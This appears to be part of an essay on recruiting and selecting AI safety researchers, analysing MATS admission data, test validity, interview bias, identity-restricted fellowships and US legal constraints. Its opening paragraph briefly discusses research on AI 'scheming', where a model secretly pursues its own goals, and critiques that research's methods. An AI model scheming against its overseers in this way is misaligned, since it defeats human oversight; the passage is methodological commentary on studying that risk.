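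The history of psychology also offers AI safety researchers a warning about weak evidence. In the 1970s, several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. When Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he saw that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, risks the same mistakes: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and a small group of researchers who expect to find what they are looking for. They take the danger seriously and want better experiments. Their comparison gives other researchers specific faults to look for, such as a prompt that all but tells the model to misbehave, though it does not show that any particular finding about scheming is false.

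## Selecting people from a wider pool without lowering the standard

According to the talent argument, widening a field should raise the standard, although people who are wary of widening often expect it to fall. If some able people never apply, or selectors overlook them, a programme that finds them can fill the same places with better researchers. This reasoning doesn't depend on newcomers thinking differently from anyone else, so the weak evidence on diverse teams doesn't count against it.

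A wider pool helps only if selectors can tell which applicants are good. Suppose a programme has 120 places and 1,100 applicants whose ability follows a bell curve. If it could measure ability perfectly, the people it chose would average about 1.7 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) above the typical applicant. With 2,200 applicants of the same quality, they would average about 2.0. No real test is perfect, so the actual gain is this difference of about 0.3 multiplied by the test's predictive validity, which is the correlation between test scores and later performance. At a validity of 0.5, doubling the pool improves the chosen group's performance by about 0.16 standard deviations. At 0.2, the improvement is about 0.06, which few programmes would notice.

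The argument also depends on the extra applicants being roughly as able as the first ones. They might be less able if they had stayed away because they correctly judged that they would fail. Evidence from university admissions suggests that many able people stay away too. In an experiment reported in *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski and colleagues, 2021), the University of Michigan promised free tuition to high-achieving pupils from low-income families at randomly chosen schools. The promise was not expected to increase their average aid, but 68% of them applied, compared with 26% of similar pupils at other schools. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment in AI safety.

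### Which population a programme should try to match

Some recruiters for the field think its demographics should aim to match those of its recruiting pool. They argue that if four in five computer science students are men, most of the best technical safety researchers will be men too, and that a small fellowship cannot change who studies computing. They think pushing further would bring diminishing returns and harder trade-offs. Others accept that the pool limits what a programme can achieve but think the field should still help to improve the pool. They might compare the field with everyone who holds a science doctorate, or with the staff of established policy institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

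It is fairer to judge a selection process against its recruiting pool than against the whole population, since selectors can choose only among people who apply. The whole population is also a poor target for a fellowship, which can't settle who should have a say in decisions about AI by changing whom it trains. But the field still does poorly when compared with its pool. Only about one in ten of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were women, which is low even for computing. Programmes also partly choose their pools. MATS, a mentored research fellowship, accepts people from policy, economics, biology and public health as well as machine learning, and a programme that advertised only in computer science departments would have a different pool.

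### How MATS chose among 2,200 applicants

The most detailed evidence on selection in the field is an analysis of five cohorts by MATS (2026), dated 10 May. It names no author, but it almost certainly comes from inside the organisation, because it relies on MATS's own application records and mentors' ratings and mentions work by the person who runs the application process. It is an unreviewed working analysis, and some of its conclusions contradict its own figures. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table below that conclusion shows the share falling from 44% to 35%.

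Cohort 10, which ran in the summer of 2026, was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each group of mentors had reviewed its own. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

1. 2,203 people described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and strategy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991.
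2. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against a rubric. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Across all tracks, 804 people went through.
3. Mentors reviewed the people who had applied to work with them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put 63 on a waiting list.

The rubric could disadvantage people from other fields. It multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An accomplished biologist could lose 40% of the research score. This weighting is defensible because a 12-week fellowship leaves little time to retrain, but it fits poorly with the cohort's open call, in which MATS welcomed people whom traditional pipelines might overlook.

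### Similar success rates for men and women

The figures below come from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, except women's share of applicants, which is calculated from its table. Success means acceptance in the earlier cohorts, and an offer or a waiting-list place in the later ones.

| Cohort | Women's share of applicants who gave a gender | Men who succeeded | Women who succeeded |
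|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women did better in two cohorts and men in the other two. Over all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women succeeded. The difference in cohort 10 could easily be due to chance, but with only 30 successful women, men's true success rate could also be about four percentage points higher than women's. The table covers 1,373 of that cohort's applicants and 107 of the 189 who succeeded, so the missing people could change the comparison.

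Even a complete table could not show whether the selection was fair. If women applied only when they were very well qualified, while men applied more freely, the women would be stronger on average, and equal success rates would mean that MATS was holding them to a higher standard. If the women were weaker on average, equal rates would mean that MATS was holding men to a higher standard. To distinguish these cases, MATS could compare the later performance of men and women who barely got in, but it has not published this comparison.

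Offer rates also differed by track in cohort 10, with 6.4% of applicants to the empirical track getting offers, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy. Among the programme's 2024 applicants, women tended to be more interested in governance than men. If that was still true in cohort 10, women could have had a lower overall success rate even if each track accepted women and men at the same rate.

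### Why a useful test can look useless

Applicants to the cohorts before the tenth took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who got in and with how mentors later rated them. For admission, it uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The coding test predicted admission fairly well in cohorts 7 to 9, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78.

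Test scores did not predict mentors' ratings among the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort for whom MATS had both. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The recommendation may be right, but the correlations are weak support for it, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Observing only those who passed a selection usually weakens a correlation, an effect known as range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

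ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This holds when the programme selects on the test alone and the relationship is linear. Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.40 and selection halves the spread of scores. The correlation among those selected is then 0.20 / √0.88, or about 0.21. A respectable test therefore looks poor, even though neither the test nor the applicants have changed.

The same effect appears elsewhere in the analysis. MATS reports that its cohort 10 rubric score predicted which empirical applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a similar problem in an effective altruism fellowship at Yale. The organisers accepted that range restriction might matter in the two cohorts where they interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places,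 but thought it should matter less in the spring cohorts, when they admitted most applicants.

Range restriction alone would not explain MATS's results, though, if the test really had a validity of 0.40. The formula reduces 0.40 only to 0.21, while the three cohorts together suggest a correlation among fellows between about −0.2 and +0.1. Range restriction also can't turn a positive correlation negative. But MATS did not select on the coding test alone, and admitting weak coders for their other strengths can make the correlation negative.

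For example, take nine applicants, one for each combination of 0, 1 or 2 points for coding and 0, 1 or 2 points for research judgement. Assume that later performance equals the coding score plus three times the research score. Coding helps, and among all nine its correlation with performance is 0.32. Now admit the three people with at least 3 points in total:

| Coding | Research judgement | Later performance |
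|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

The weaker coder was admitted only because of excellent research judgement, and performs better than the two stronger coders' average of 6.5. Among these three, the correlation between coding and performance is −0.19, close to the lowest figure MATS found. A programme that dropped the coding test on this evidence would lose useful information.

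The published figures don't show whether this happened at MATS, but a small trial in cohort 10 points in the coding test's favour. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants who failed the rubric stage but went through to mentors because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Mentors ranked five of them, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had gone through normally. That comparison favours the coders, since the applicants in the second group were hardly typical borderline cases. Their rubric scores averaged 0.06, while those of the people MATS rejected averaged 1.78. It is fairer to compare the coders with everyone who reached mentors on the empirical track, 19% of whom were ranked. The coders' rate was 36%, but with so few people the true rate could be below 19%. Being ranked is also another selection decision, so it doesn't show how the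 person would perform.

### What mentors' ratings measure

The mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission, and the last two favour people who already know the field and share its aims. A single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the ratings, which MATS interprets as a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every rating. The coding test's correlation with domain skill was close to zero, between −0.12 and +0.08, while its correlation with mission alignment was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Mentors seem to have marked strong coders down mostly for commitment rather than competence.

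MATS also tried to predict the ratings from several parts of the application at once. Its summary reports that these explained at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, but MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. Each calculation used several predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows, so part of the fit is probably due to chance and would disappear with new applicants. Range restriction has the opposite effect, making the application look less predictive than it is.

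Whichever figure is most accurate, most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. MATS suggests that much depends on what happens after admission, such as how well a fellow gets on with a mentor or whether a project works out. It concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that exact rankings among the top fifth are largely guesswork. That seems reasonable, although better measures might distinguish more clearly between applicants.

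### References and the right opinions

References depend on whom an applicant has already worked for, whereas a coding test is at least open to anyone with a computer. In cohort 10, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the other applicants, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. MATS calls such a referee the easiest way to tell whether a person is in the field, and recommends showing this more prominently to reviewers.

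There is little evidence that these references predict performance, although a good one from someone who knows the work can be very informative and busy mentors have reason to want one. In cohort 9, the only one with the necessary data, the 32 fellows who had such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 in mentors' ratings, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added nothing to predictions once reviewers' own scores were included. An academic referee in AI or machine learning also helped cohort 10 applicants, yet cohort 9 fellows with one had lower ratings than those without (7.18 compared with 7.67).

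Highlighting the flag would therefore favour insiders and give reviewers little new information. A capable engineer in Nairobi with no local AI safety employer cannot supply the preferred kind of referee. MATS could instead ask referees from any field to describe a specific piece of work and what the applicant contributed to it. Mentors may find it harder to calibrate referees from outside the field, but those referees can still report what they saw.

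MATS also screened applicants for their opinions. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants ranked various risks from AI and got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. The score might identify people who have misunderstood what the programme is for. But a well-informed applicant who disagrees with the organisers about which risks matter most could equally get a low score, which would reduce viewpoint diversity without raising competence. Asking applicants to defend their ranking, and grading how well they do so, would be fairer but slower.

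### Work samples, structured interviews and hidden names

Research on hiring in general gives some guidance on better measures. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) combined earlier results for many jobs. Structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale, had an average validity of 0.42. Work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, had 0.33, and unstructured interviews had 0.19. Older estimates were higher, at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.54 for work samples, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for range restriction. Black and white American candidates' scores also differed less on structured interviews than on work samples or tests of cognitive ability, which makes structured interviews attractive to an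 employer who cares about both access and quality.

These averages come mostly from ordinary jobs, and a work sample for research is harder to design. MATS was able to compare measures when Anthropic and OpenAI gave some cohort 10 applicants a five-hour research engineering exercise that they had designed independently. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 applicants who completed the exercise, performance correlated at 0.05 with the rubric score and 0.15 with the coding test. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here as well.

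A live interview can introduce bias even when it tests a technical skill. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) analysed 60,000 practice interviews on a website where software engineers take turns solving coding problems over video and then rate each other. Participants rated women's code about 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's. Small penalties matter when few people get through. In a programme that admits the top 5.7% on such a rating (MATS's overall admission rate in cohort 10), a penalty of that size would cut a group's success rate to about 4.5%.

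Some of the gap could reflect real differences in the code. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Better Information Reduce Gender Discrimination in the Technology Industry?* (2023), about half of the gap remained after Amer and colleagues accounted for participants' backgrounds and the results of automated tests of whether the code worked. They then used two field experiments to try to identify the cause.

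In the first, the website gave some pairs access to the automated tests before they rated each other. Ratings rose, but the gap did not shrink, as it should have if interviewers had marked women down because they wrongly expected worse code. The randomisation was imperfect because anyone paired with a user who already had the tests got them too, though the result held in several checks.

In the second, computer science students rated code from the website without any video, seeing the coder's first name on half of the pieces and only initials on the rest. Without the conversation, the gap between men's and women's ratings largely disappeared, and hiding women's names made no detectable difference. On the website, the gap widened by 2.6% of a standard deviation for each additional 15 minutes of the session. In recordings from a similar service, interviewers seemed more condescending and harsher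 with women, and women seemed to apologise more. However, an AI model coded the behaviour, and the links to ratings are only correlations.

The results for race were different. In the 2023 version, coders who were neither white nor East Asian got lower ratings than others with equally good test results, and showing first names was enough to widen the gap. Hiding names may reduce one kind of bias but not another. These were practice interviews with no job at stake, and the raters in the second experiment were students, so real selectors could behave differently. Still, in *Decoding gender bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre recommend assessing the code separately from the face-to-face interview, which is easy to do. A safety fellowship could have one person grade an exercise without meeting the applicant and another ask about research plans.

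Broader support for this comes from Brazil, where a reform required public employers to use impartial hiring methods. A study that Amer and colleagues cite found that women's scores and their share of new hires rose. The increases were largest where employers had replaced interviews and oral exams with a mix of interviews and blindly marked written tests.

Blinding can also backfire. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a French experiment in which firms that received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview candidates from minority backgrounds. The firms had volunteered, and many were probably already inclined to favour such candidates. Anonymity also prevented them from allowing for disadvantage when they saw a career gap. MATS partly blinded its review for its tenth cohort and saw no visible change in the relative success of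 men and women, but it changed so much else at the same time that this is weak evidence about the effect of blinding.

### Open calls, outreach, blinding and quotas

An open call gives the most people a chance, though only those who hear about it and can afford to take part. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 in cohort 7 to 2,210 in cohort 10, and the number of women known to have succeeded rose from 14 to 30. There is no sign that quality fell. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, and cohort 10 has no ratings yet. But mentors may judge fellows against one another, which would hide a gradual change in either direction. The main drawback is the time needed to read the applications. A programme with too many to read will rely more on automated graders and on quick signals such as a familiar referee, which can make it less open.

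Targeted outreach changes who applies without changing the admission standard, so its effect on quality depends on whom it reaches. The Michigan experiment shows how large the effect can be when capable people have misunderstood their prospects. Outreach to people who are not yet prepared mostly leads to rejections unless someone also trains them, as some programmes restricted to particular groups do. Blinding adds no applicants, but it can help selectors judge existing ones better at stages where a name or university would otherwise influence them.

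Quotas guarantee access, but opponents object that they must lower quality. How much they lower it depends on how many applicants come from the group the quota favours. In the earlier example of 120 places and 2,200 applicants, suppose that men and women are equally able and that the programme measures ability perfectly. If 31% of applicants are women, reserving half of the places for them lowers the average ability of those admitted by only about 0.04 standard deviations, far less than the 0.3 gained by doubling the pool. If 10% are women, the same quota lowers it by about 0.28, nearly the whole gain. Real measures are much less accurate, which shrinks both the loss and the gain.

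Quotas can occasionally raise quality. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (2017), Besley and colleagues found that when Sweden's Social Democrats required men and women to alternate on their electoral lists, the competence of the party's male politicians improved most where the rule had the greatest effect, apparently because it displaced mediocre men. This result may not carry over to research fellowships, and a quota can also lead others to suspect that able people were chosen for their gender. American employment law generally forbids hiring quotas based on sex or race.

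A less rigid approach is to set a firm minimum and consider variety only among people who meet it. MATS chose its mentors in roughly this way. It accepted candidates its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, then picked some rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly because it suspected the advisers were biased. For fellows, the minimum should be based on what the project needs. If a programme can't reliably rank the people who meet that minimum, it loses little by also considering what the cohort lacks.

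To find out how much it gives up, a programme could fill some places by lottery among applicants just above and just below its usual cut-off, then have people assess their finished work without knowing who came from which side. If the two groups did equally well, the cut-off would be excluding people for no good reason. The lottery would also reduce the range restriction that makes the current figures so hard to interpret, because it would admit people the programme normally turns away.

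## Fellowships and mentoring for people outside the usual routes

Better selection does little for able people who have had no chance to gain what selectors look for, such as relevant research experience and a referee from an AI safety organisation. Several smaller programmes try to offer that experience and those contacts to people who lack them because of their gender, race, country or academic field.

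### From recruitment to a job

Most of these programmes follow the same sequence. Recruiters look for people who would not have applied elsewhere and check that they can do the work. Fellows learn the field's methods, then spend a few months on a supervised research project. By the end, they should have work to show employers, a supervisor who can vouch for it, and contacts who hear about jobs.

A fellowship can fail at any step. Recruiters may find people who were already on their way into the field. The training may be too hard for some fellows, or a supervisor may be too busy to notice that a project has stalled. A fellow who does everything well may still find that nobody is hiring.

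Results from Condor Camp, a short introductory course, show that reducing one barrier to entering the field can reveal others. The camp brought together 24 participants in South Africa in November 2024. The number who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 before the camp to eight afterwards, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. A third of participants applied for entry-level positions and all of them passed the first screening, but only 8% of participants, about two people, got any further.

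### Five programmes compared

Athena offers women and people of other marginalised genders remote mentoring in technical alignment research, plus a week together in person. For its first round, in early 2024, it asked applicants for some research or technical experience. Its founder, Claire Short, interviewed applicants together with another safety researcher. That round had 13 fellows and 12 mentors, and Athena reports that some participants went on to MATS and similar programmes. The latest round appears to be the one advertised in *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*.

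Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) tests applicants more formally. According to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026), applicants who pass an initial review take a coding test for technical tracks or a work test for other tracks, and mentors choose among those who pass. BASE planned four weeks of training and eight weeks of supervised research for its first cohort. It aimed for at least 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to publish something and 60% to move on to a job, internship or further fellowship. It does not seem to have published whether it met these targets.

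BASE's original budget was $350,950, including stipends of $4,800 each for 30 fellows. But its *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* reports that BASE raised only about $15,000 over 12 months. It still trained 20 fellows from the first cohort and scheduled a second for September to December 2026. BASE also teaches a course based on ARENA, a set of coding exercises for people entering technical safety work. Its latest funding request, for $50,000, would cover 40 people on that course, with stipends averaging $220.

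The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can work together, including how to stop AI systems from colluding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the programme accepted ten fellows, about one in 100 applicants. One fellow, Omer Abead, designed a test of whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information.

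The fellowship was in Africa, but only two of the eight countries its fellows came from, South Africa and Sudan, were African. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the programme, attracted more than 1,000 applicants, including people from Oxford and Stanford and people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The 1% acceptance rate therefore reflects the number of places and the generous terms more than how many people the programme found outside the usual routes.

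In Latin America, the AISAR scholarship programme places students with researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for a six-month programme aimed at master's students and recent graduates. Six scholars took part in late 2025 and the next round has 15 places, according to *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a funding request from the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH).

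PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits mostly people who have or are close to finishing a doctorate in fields such as neuroscience, ecology, philosophy and linguistics, and pairs them with alignment researchers. Applicants submit a written application and go through three rounds of interviews, during which they develop a project and find a mentor. PIBBSS has run fellowships since 2022 and planned its next one for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

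| Programme | Whom it admits | What fellows do | Money | Latest known round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Women and other marginalised genders, with some research or technical experience | About 10 weeks of part-time mentored research, one week in person | $20,000 raised on Manifund for the first round, $8,000 for the second | Autumn 2025 |
| BASE | Black researchers, students and professionals | About 13 weeks of part-time remote training and research | About $15,000 raised in 12 months | September to December 2026 |
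| Cape Town fellowship | Anyone, at any career stage | Three months of full-time research | About $20,500 per fellow | January to April 2026 |
| AISAR | Students and recent graduates in Buenos Aires | Six months of mentored research | $77,000 grant | Second round, 15 places |
| PIBBSS | Mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields | About three months of full-time research | $3,000 a month, plus housing and a return flight | November 2026 to February 2027 |

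The full-time programmes can ask people to leave a job because they pay stipends. The University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) offered fellows $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights, and stipends made up 46% of the programme's costs. Athena and BASE are much cheaper and fit around other work, but they leave less time for research.

PIBBSS has published the most about what its fellows produced. In its *Retrospective* on the 2024 round, six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into separate "features". He found that features tend to appear together in patterns that would be unlikely if they were independent. This is relevant to how researchers interpret these tools, and his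 work is a fairly good example of someone from another science contributing to technical safety work.

PIBBSS reports that it has at least 73 alumni and that some now work at Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and Britain's AI Security Institute. BAISH reports that it has helped at least five members, including its own directors, into full-time safety jobs. Neither gives the share of former fellows who work in safety, so it is unclear whether these careers are typical.

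### The argument over Athena

Short announced Athena in November 2023 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. She argued that varied teams produce more innovative solutions and that women benefit from programmes of their own. A commenter called Larks checked the announcement's four sources and found them weak. One was a study of a single women's software project with seven members, and another surveyed 74 participants in a programme for women in science. Neither had a control group, and in both, the researcher was also a participant. The third was a magazine article, mostly about male researchers overlooking women's needs in areas such as medicine and car safety, and the fourth was a web page quoting Oxfam.

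Larks added that it would have been fair enough to argue simply that some women prefer women-only programmes and that offering one helps recruitment. Short replied that she regretted emphasising the papers. She had based the programme mainly on interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which revealed recurring problems, and she wanted to keep qualified women who might otherwise leave.

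Another commenter, Lewis, defended Athena with a version of the talent argument: "we need everyone we can get". If able women feel unable to work on AI safety, the field loses researchers.

A woman with five years in the field supported Athena but agreed with Larks about the studies. She wrote that many of the senior researchers she approached for mentorship tried to date her and avoided her after she declined, which damaged her career. She doubted that a researcher's background makes much difference in interpretability, but thought it could help a lot in applied work such as designing evaluations.

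Commenters in the thread also disputed whether employers discriminate against women. One cited a large review which found that hiring in academic science tended to favour women. Another replied that the review had covered six kinds of bias and found parity in three, an advantage for men in two and for women in one, and that it left out sexual harassment. A woman reading the exchange said that the long rebuttals would discourage her from starting a project in the field. One of the critics answered that people should not relax their standards of evidence just because a project has good intentions.

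Larks was right about the studies, and Lewis's argument is the strongest reason offered for the programme. But that argument depends on two claims: that obstacles are driving able women away, and that a short mentoring programme helps them stay. Interviews and personal accounts are reasonable evidence for the first claim, though they miss women who never entered the field. They provide much less evidence that mentoring helps women stay.

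### Whether separate programmes stigmatise

A common objection to restricted programmes is that employers may assume the alumni got in by an easier route. Fellows might then gain training but lose credibility, and employers could have the same doubts about women or Black researchers who never attended such a programme.

A programme can reduce this risk by testing applicants on the work itself, as BASE does, and by publishing what its fellows produce. It also helps when alumni succeed in open competition, as the Athena participants who entered MATS did. People who dislike separate programmes can still apply to open ones, provided those don't start steering women or Black applicants to Athena or BASE instead.

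Being the only woman in the room can also make a person stand out. The researcher who defended Athena wrote that she was often the only woman at meetings and workshops, and a 2024 fellow quoted in Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women* said that seeing so many men had led her to subconsciously think of the field as male. These accounts show a benefit that a mixed programme might not provide, but nobody seems to have measured the stigma in AI safety. A researcher could measure it fairly cheaply by asking people who hire for safety jobs to rate otherwise identical CVs, some listing a restricted fellowship and others an open one.

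### Too few supervisors and too few jobs

Lewis's argument is weaker if the field cannot supervise or employ the people it attracts. A mentor who takes on an Athena fellow may have less time for another candidate, and the two candidates may later compete for the same job.

Supervision is scarce. Athena had almost one mentor for every fellow, and Short was still asking for recommendations of more mentors afterwards. BASE rated a shortage of qualified mentors as one of its most likely causes of failure, and warned that some fellows might produce work below the field's standards as a result. It received more than 50 mentor applications before its first cohort, but those applicants may not all have been able to supervise safety research.

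BAISH reports that it has helped place 20 members in outside fellowships and training programmes, and five in full-time jobs. The difference could mean that people need several stages of training, which is normal in research. It could also mean that the same people are moving from one programme to another because there are too few jobs.

Some programmes increase the number of supervisors as well as new researchers. PIBBSS's 2024 fellows included Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, who may go on to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. AISAR uses established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires as mentors, so it relies less on the small group of experts in London and California. BASE gives fellows a back-up mentor and plans to have two teaching assistants support 40 people on its technical course.

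Fellowships and mentoring are good ways to spread expertise, but they don't create jobs. A programme for beginners should tell applicants how many earlier fellows found paid work in the field, because someone giving up a secure job needs that number more than a list of successful alumni.

### Whether training people means losing them

Another objection to programmes in the Global South is that they prepare people to leave. If the employers are in London and San Francisco, someone who completes a fellowship in Buenos Aires may leave Argentina to work in one of those cities. BAISH says it aims to place people "locally or abroad".

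Some people who move abroad still contribute at home. Agustín Martínez Suñé, from Argentina, attended PIBBSS in London in 2024 and received a postdoctoral offer from a leading university. He also began planning what became AISAR, which he led with Iván Arcuschin. Some emigrants send back contacts, money and research problems in this way, but we can't tell how many from the example of one unusually energetic organiser.

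Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Supports 10 Leading Latin American Scientists* (2026) describes a biomedical programme that has supported Latin American scientists in American laboratories for 35 years. Pew gives further money to those who return home to open their own laboratories, and nearly 70% of participants have done so, according to BriefGlance's *Pew Charitable Trusts Invests $2M in 10 Latin American Biomedical Researchers*. Training abroad evidently need not lead to permanent emigration. But the figure doesn't show how many would have returned without the money, and biomedical researchers can often return to established university departments, which AI safety researchers usually can't.

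The Cape Town fellowship tried to address this by bringing the training to Africa. AI Safety South Africa wanted to support growing demand for safety researchers at South African universities and to offer an alternative to people who cannot easily get visas for Britain or the United States. Since June 2025, for example, the United States has barred most new arrivals from Sudan, one of the fellows' home countries. But holding the training in Cape Town will not keep people there unless someone pays for research positions. Funders worried about emigration could follow Pew and offer fellows who return or stay a grant that covers a salary and computing for several years. It would be wrong to require fellows to stay, since that would restrict people from poorer countries in a way that nobody restricts a fellow from Switzerland.

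### American law since 2025

Programmes that restrict entry by race or gender also face legal risk, especially in the United States. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in contracts, even by private organisations that take no public money. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this law probably barred the Fearless Fund, an investment firm in Atlanta, from limiting a $20,000 grant contest to businesses owned by Black women. The fund later closed the contest as part of a settlement. A fellowship open only to Black researchers could face a similar claim if it pays a stipend in return for work.

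Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination, so a women-only programme raises different legal questions. Title VII applies to employers, including their training programmes, and Title IX to education programmes that receive federal money. A small charity that offers unpaid mentoring may fall outside both, though state law can be stricter.

The main change in 2025 was in enforcement. In January, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they do not run diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. False certification can bring heavy financial penalties. He also told agencies to identify large companies, foundations and universities that they might investigate. In July, the Justice Department advised recipients of federal money that scholarships and programmes restricted by race are generally unlawful, and warned against using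 criteria such as location as a substitute for race. This advice is not law, and opponents have challenged parts of the president's order in court.

BASE and Athena have relied largely on small private donations, so the new rules are most likely to affect them through their partners. A university with federal grants may refuse to host a programme with restricted admission, and a large foundation may decide that funding one isn't worth the risk of an investigation. Nobody seems to have sued an AI safety fellowship over its admission rules, but if a funder quietly refused to support one, there would be no public record. BASE's call for autumn 2026 was still addressed to Black applicants. In Britain, where Athena held its first retreat, such programmes have more legal freedom because the Equality Act allows some proportionate measures to help underrepresented groups.

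The safest course in the United States is to open admission to everyone and advertise widely, including through groups such as Women in Machine Learning or Black in AI. This would keep much of the benefit of outreach but lose the women-only or Black-only setting, which matters if Short is right that the setting helps people stay. In 2023, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a mentoring programme in AI forecasting for women, non-binary people and transgender people (Epoch AI, 2023). An American organisation planning something similar now would be wise to consult a lawyer first.

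### Finding out whether a fellowship works

Participants nearly always like these programmes. Condor Camp's South African participants gave it 4.71 out of 5. Carreras con Impacto, a Latin American mentoring programme, reported 10 out of 10 for the health of its community. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) reported an average recommendation score of 9.3 out of 10 and found that 14 of 16 respondents were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves advised readers to interpret the answers cautiously.

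Satisfaction doesn't show that a programme changed anyone's career. People can enjoy a course that doesn't help them enter the field, and the most determined participants might have entered it anyway. When Short sought money for a second round of Athena, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out to her that participants who went on to MATS might have got in without Athena. Short had not asked participants about this directly. The closest question was whether Athena would offer advantages they could not find elsewhere, and ten of the 12 who answered said yes.

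Asking participants more directly whether a programme made a difference helps only a little, because they are poorly placed to know what would have happened without it and may want to be kind to the organisers. According to Condor Camp, 82% of the people who attended its earlier programmes thought it unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without the camp, yet only 4% were in AI safety positions.

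A fair test must compare participants with similar people who did not attend. A lottery among applicants near the cut-off would help a programme check its selection, and could also provide this comparison if researchers kept track of the applicants who lost. Two years later, the researchers would compare everyone who was offered a place through the lottery, including those who declined or dropped out, with everyone who was not. They could count how many in each group held a research job in the field, and have each person's best piece of work graded by someone who didn't know which group that person was in.

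The difficulty is size. Let p₁ be the share of people offered a place who later work in the field and p₂ the share among those turned away. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If a fellowship doubled the share from 15% to 30%, the test would need about 118 people in each group. The Cape Town programme would take 12 rounds to reach that number even if it filled all ten places by lottery. Several programmes could get there much sooner by agreeing on the same outcomes and pooling their results.

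The lottery would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who may benefit more or less than the strongest ones. Many of those turned away will find another fellowship, so researchers should record what they did instead. If the fellows took jobs that other capable people would have filled, the programme would have changed who works in the field without adding anyone to it. That might satisfy a funder who wants a more representative field, but not one who supported Athena because of Lewis's argument.

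## Seats for affected countries and groups on official bodies

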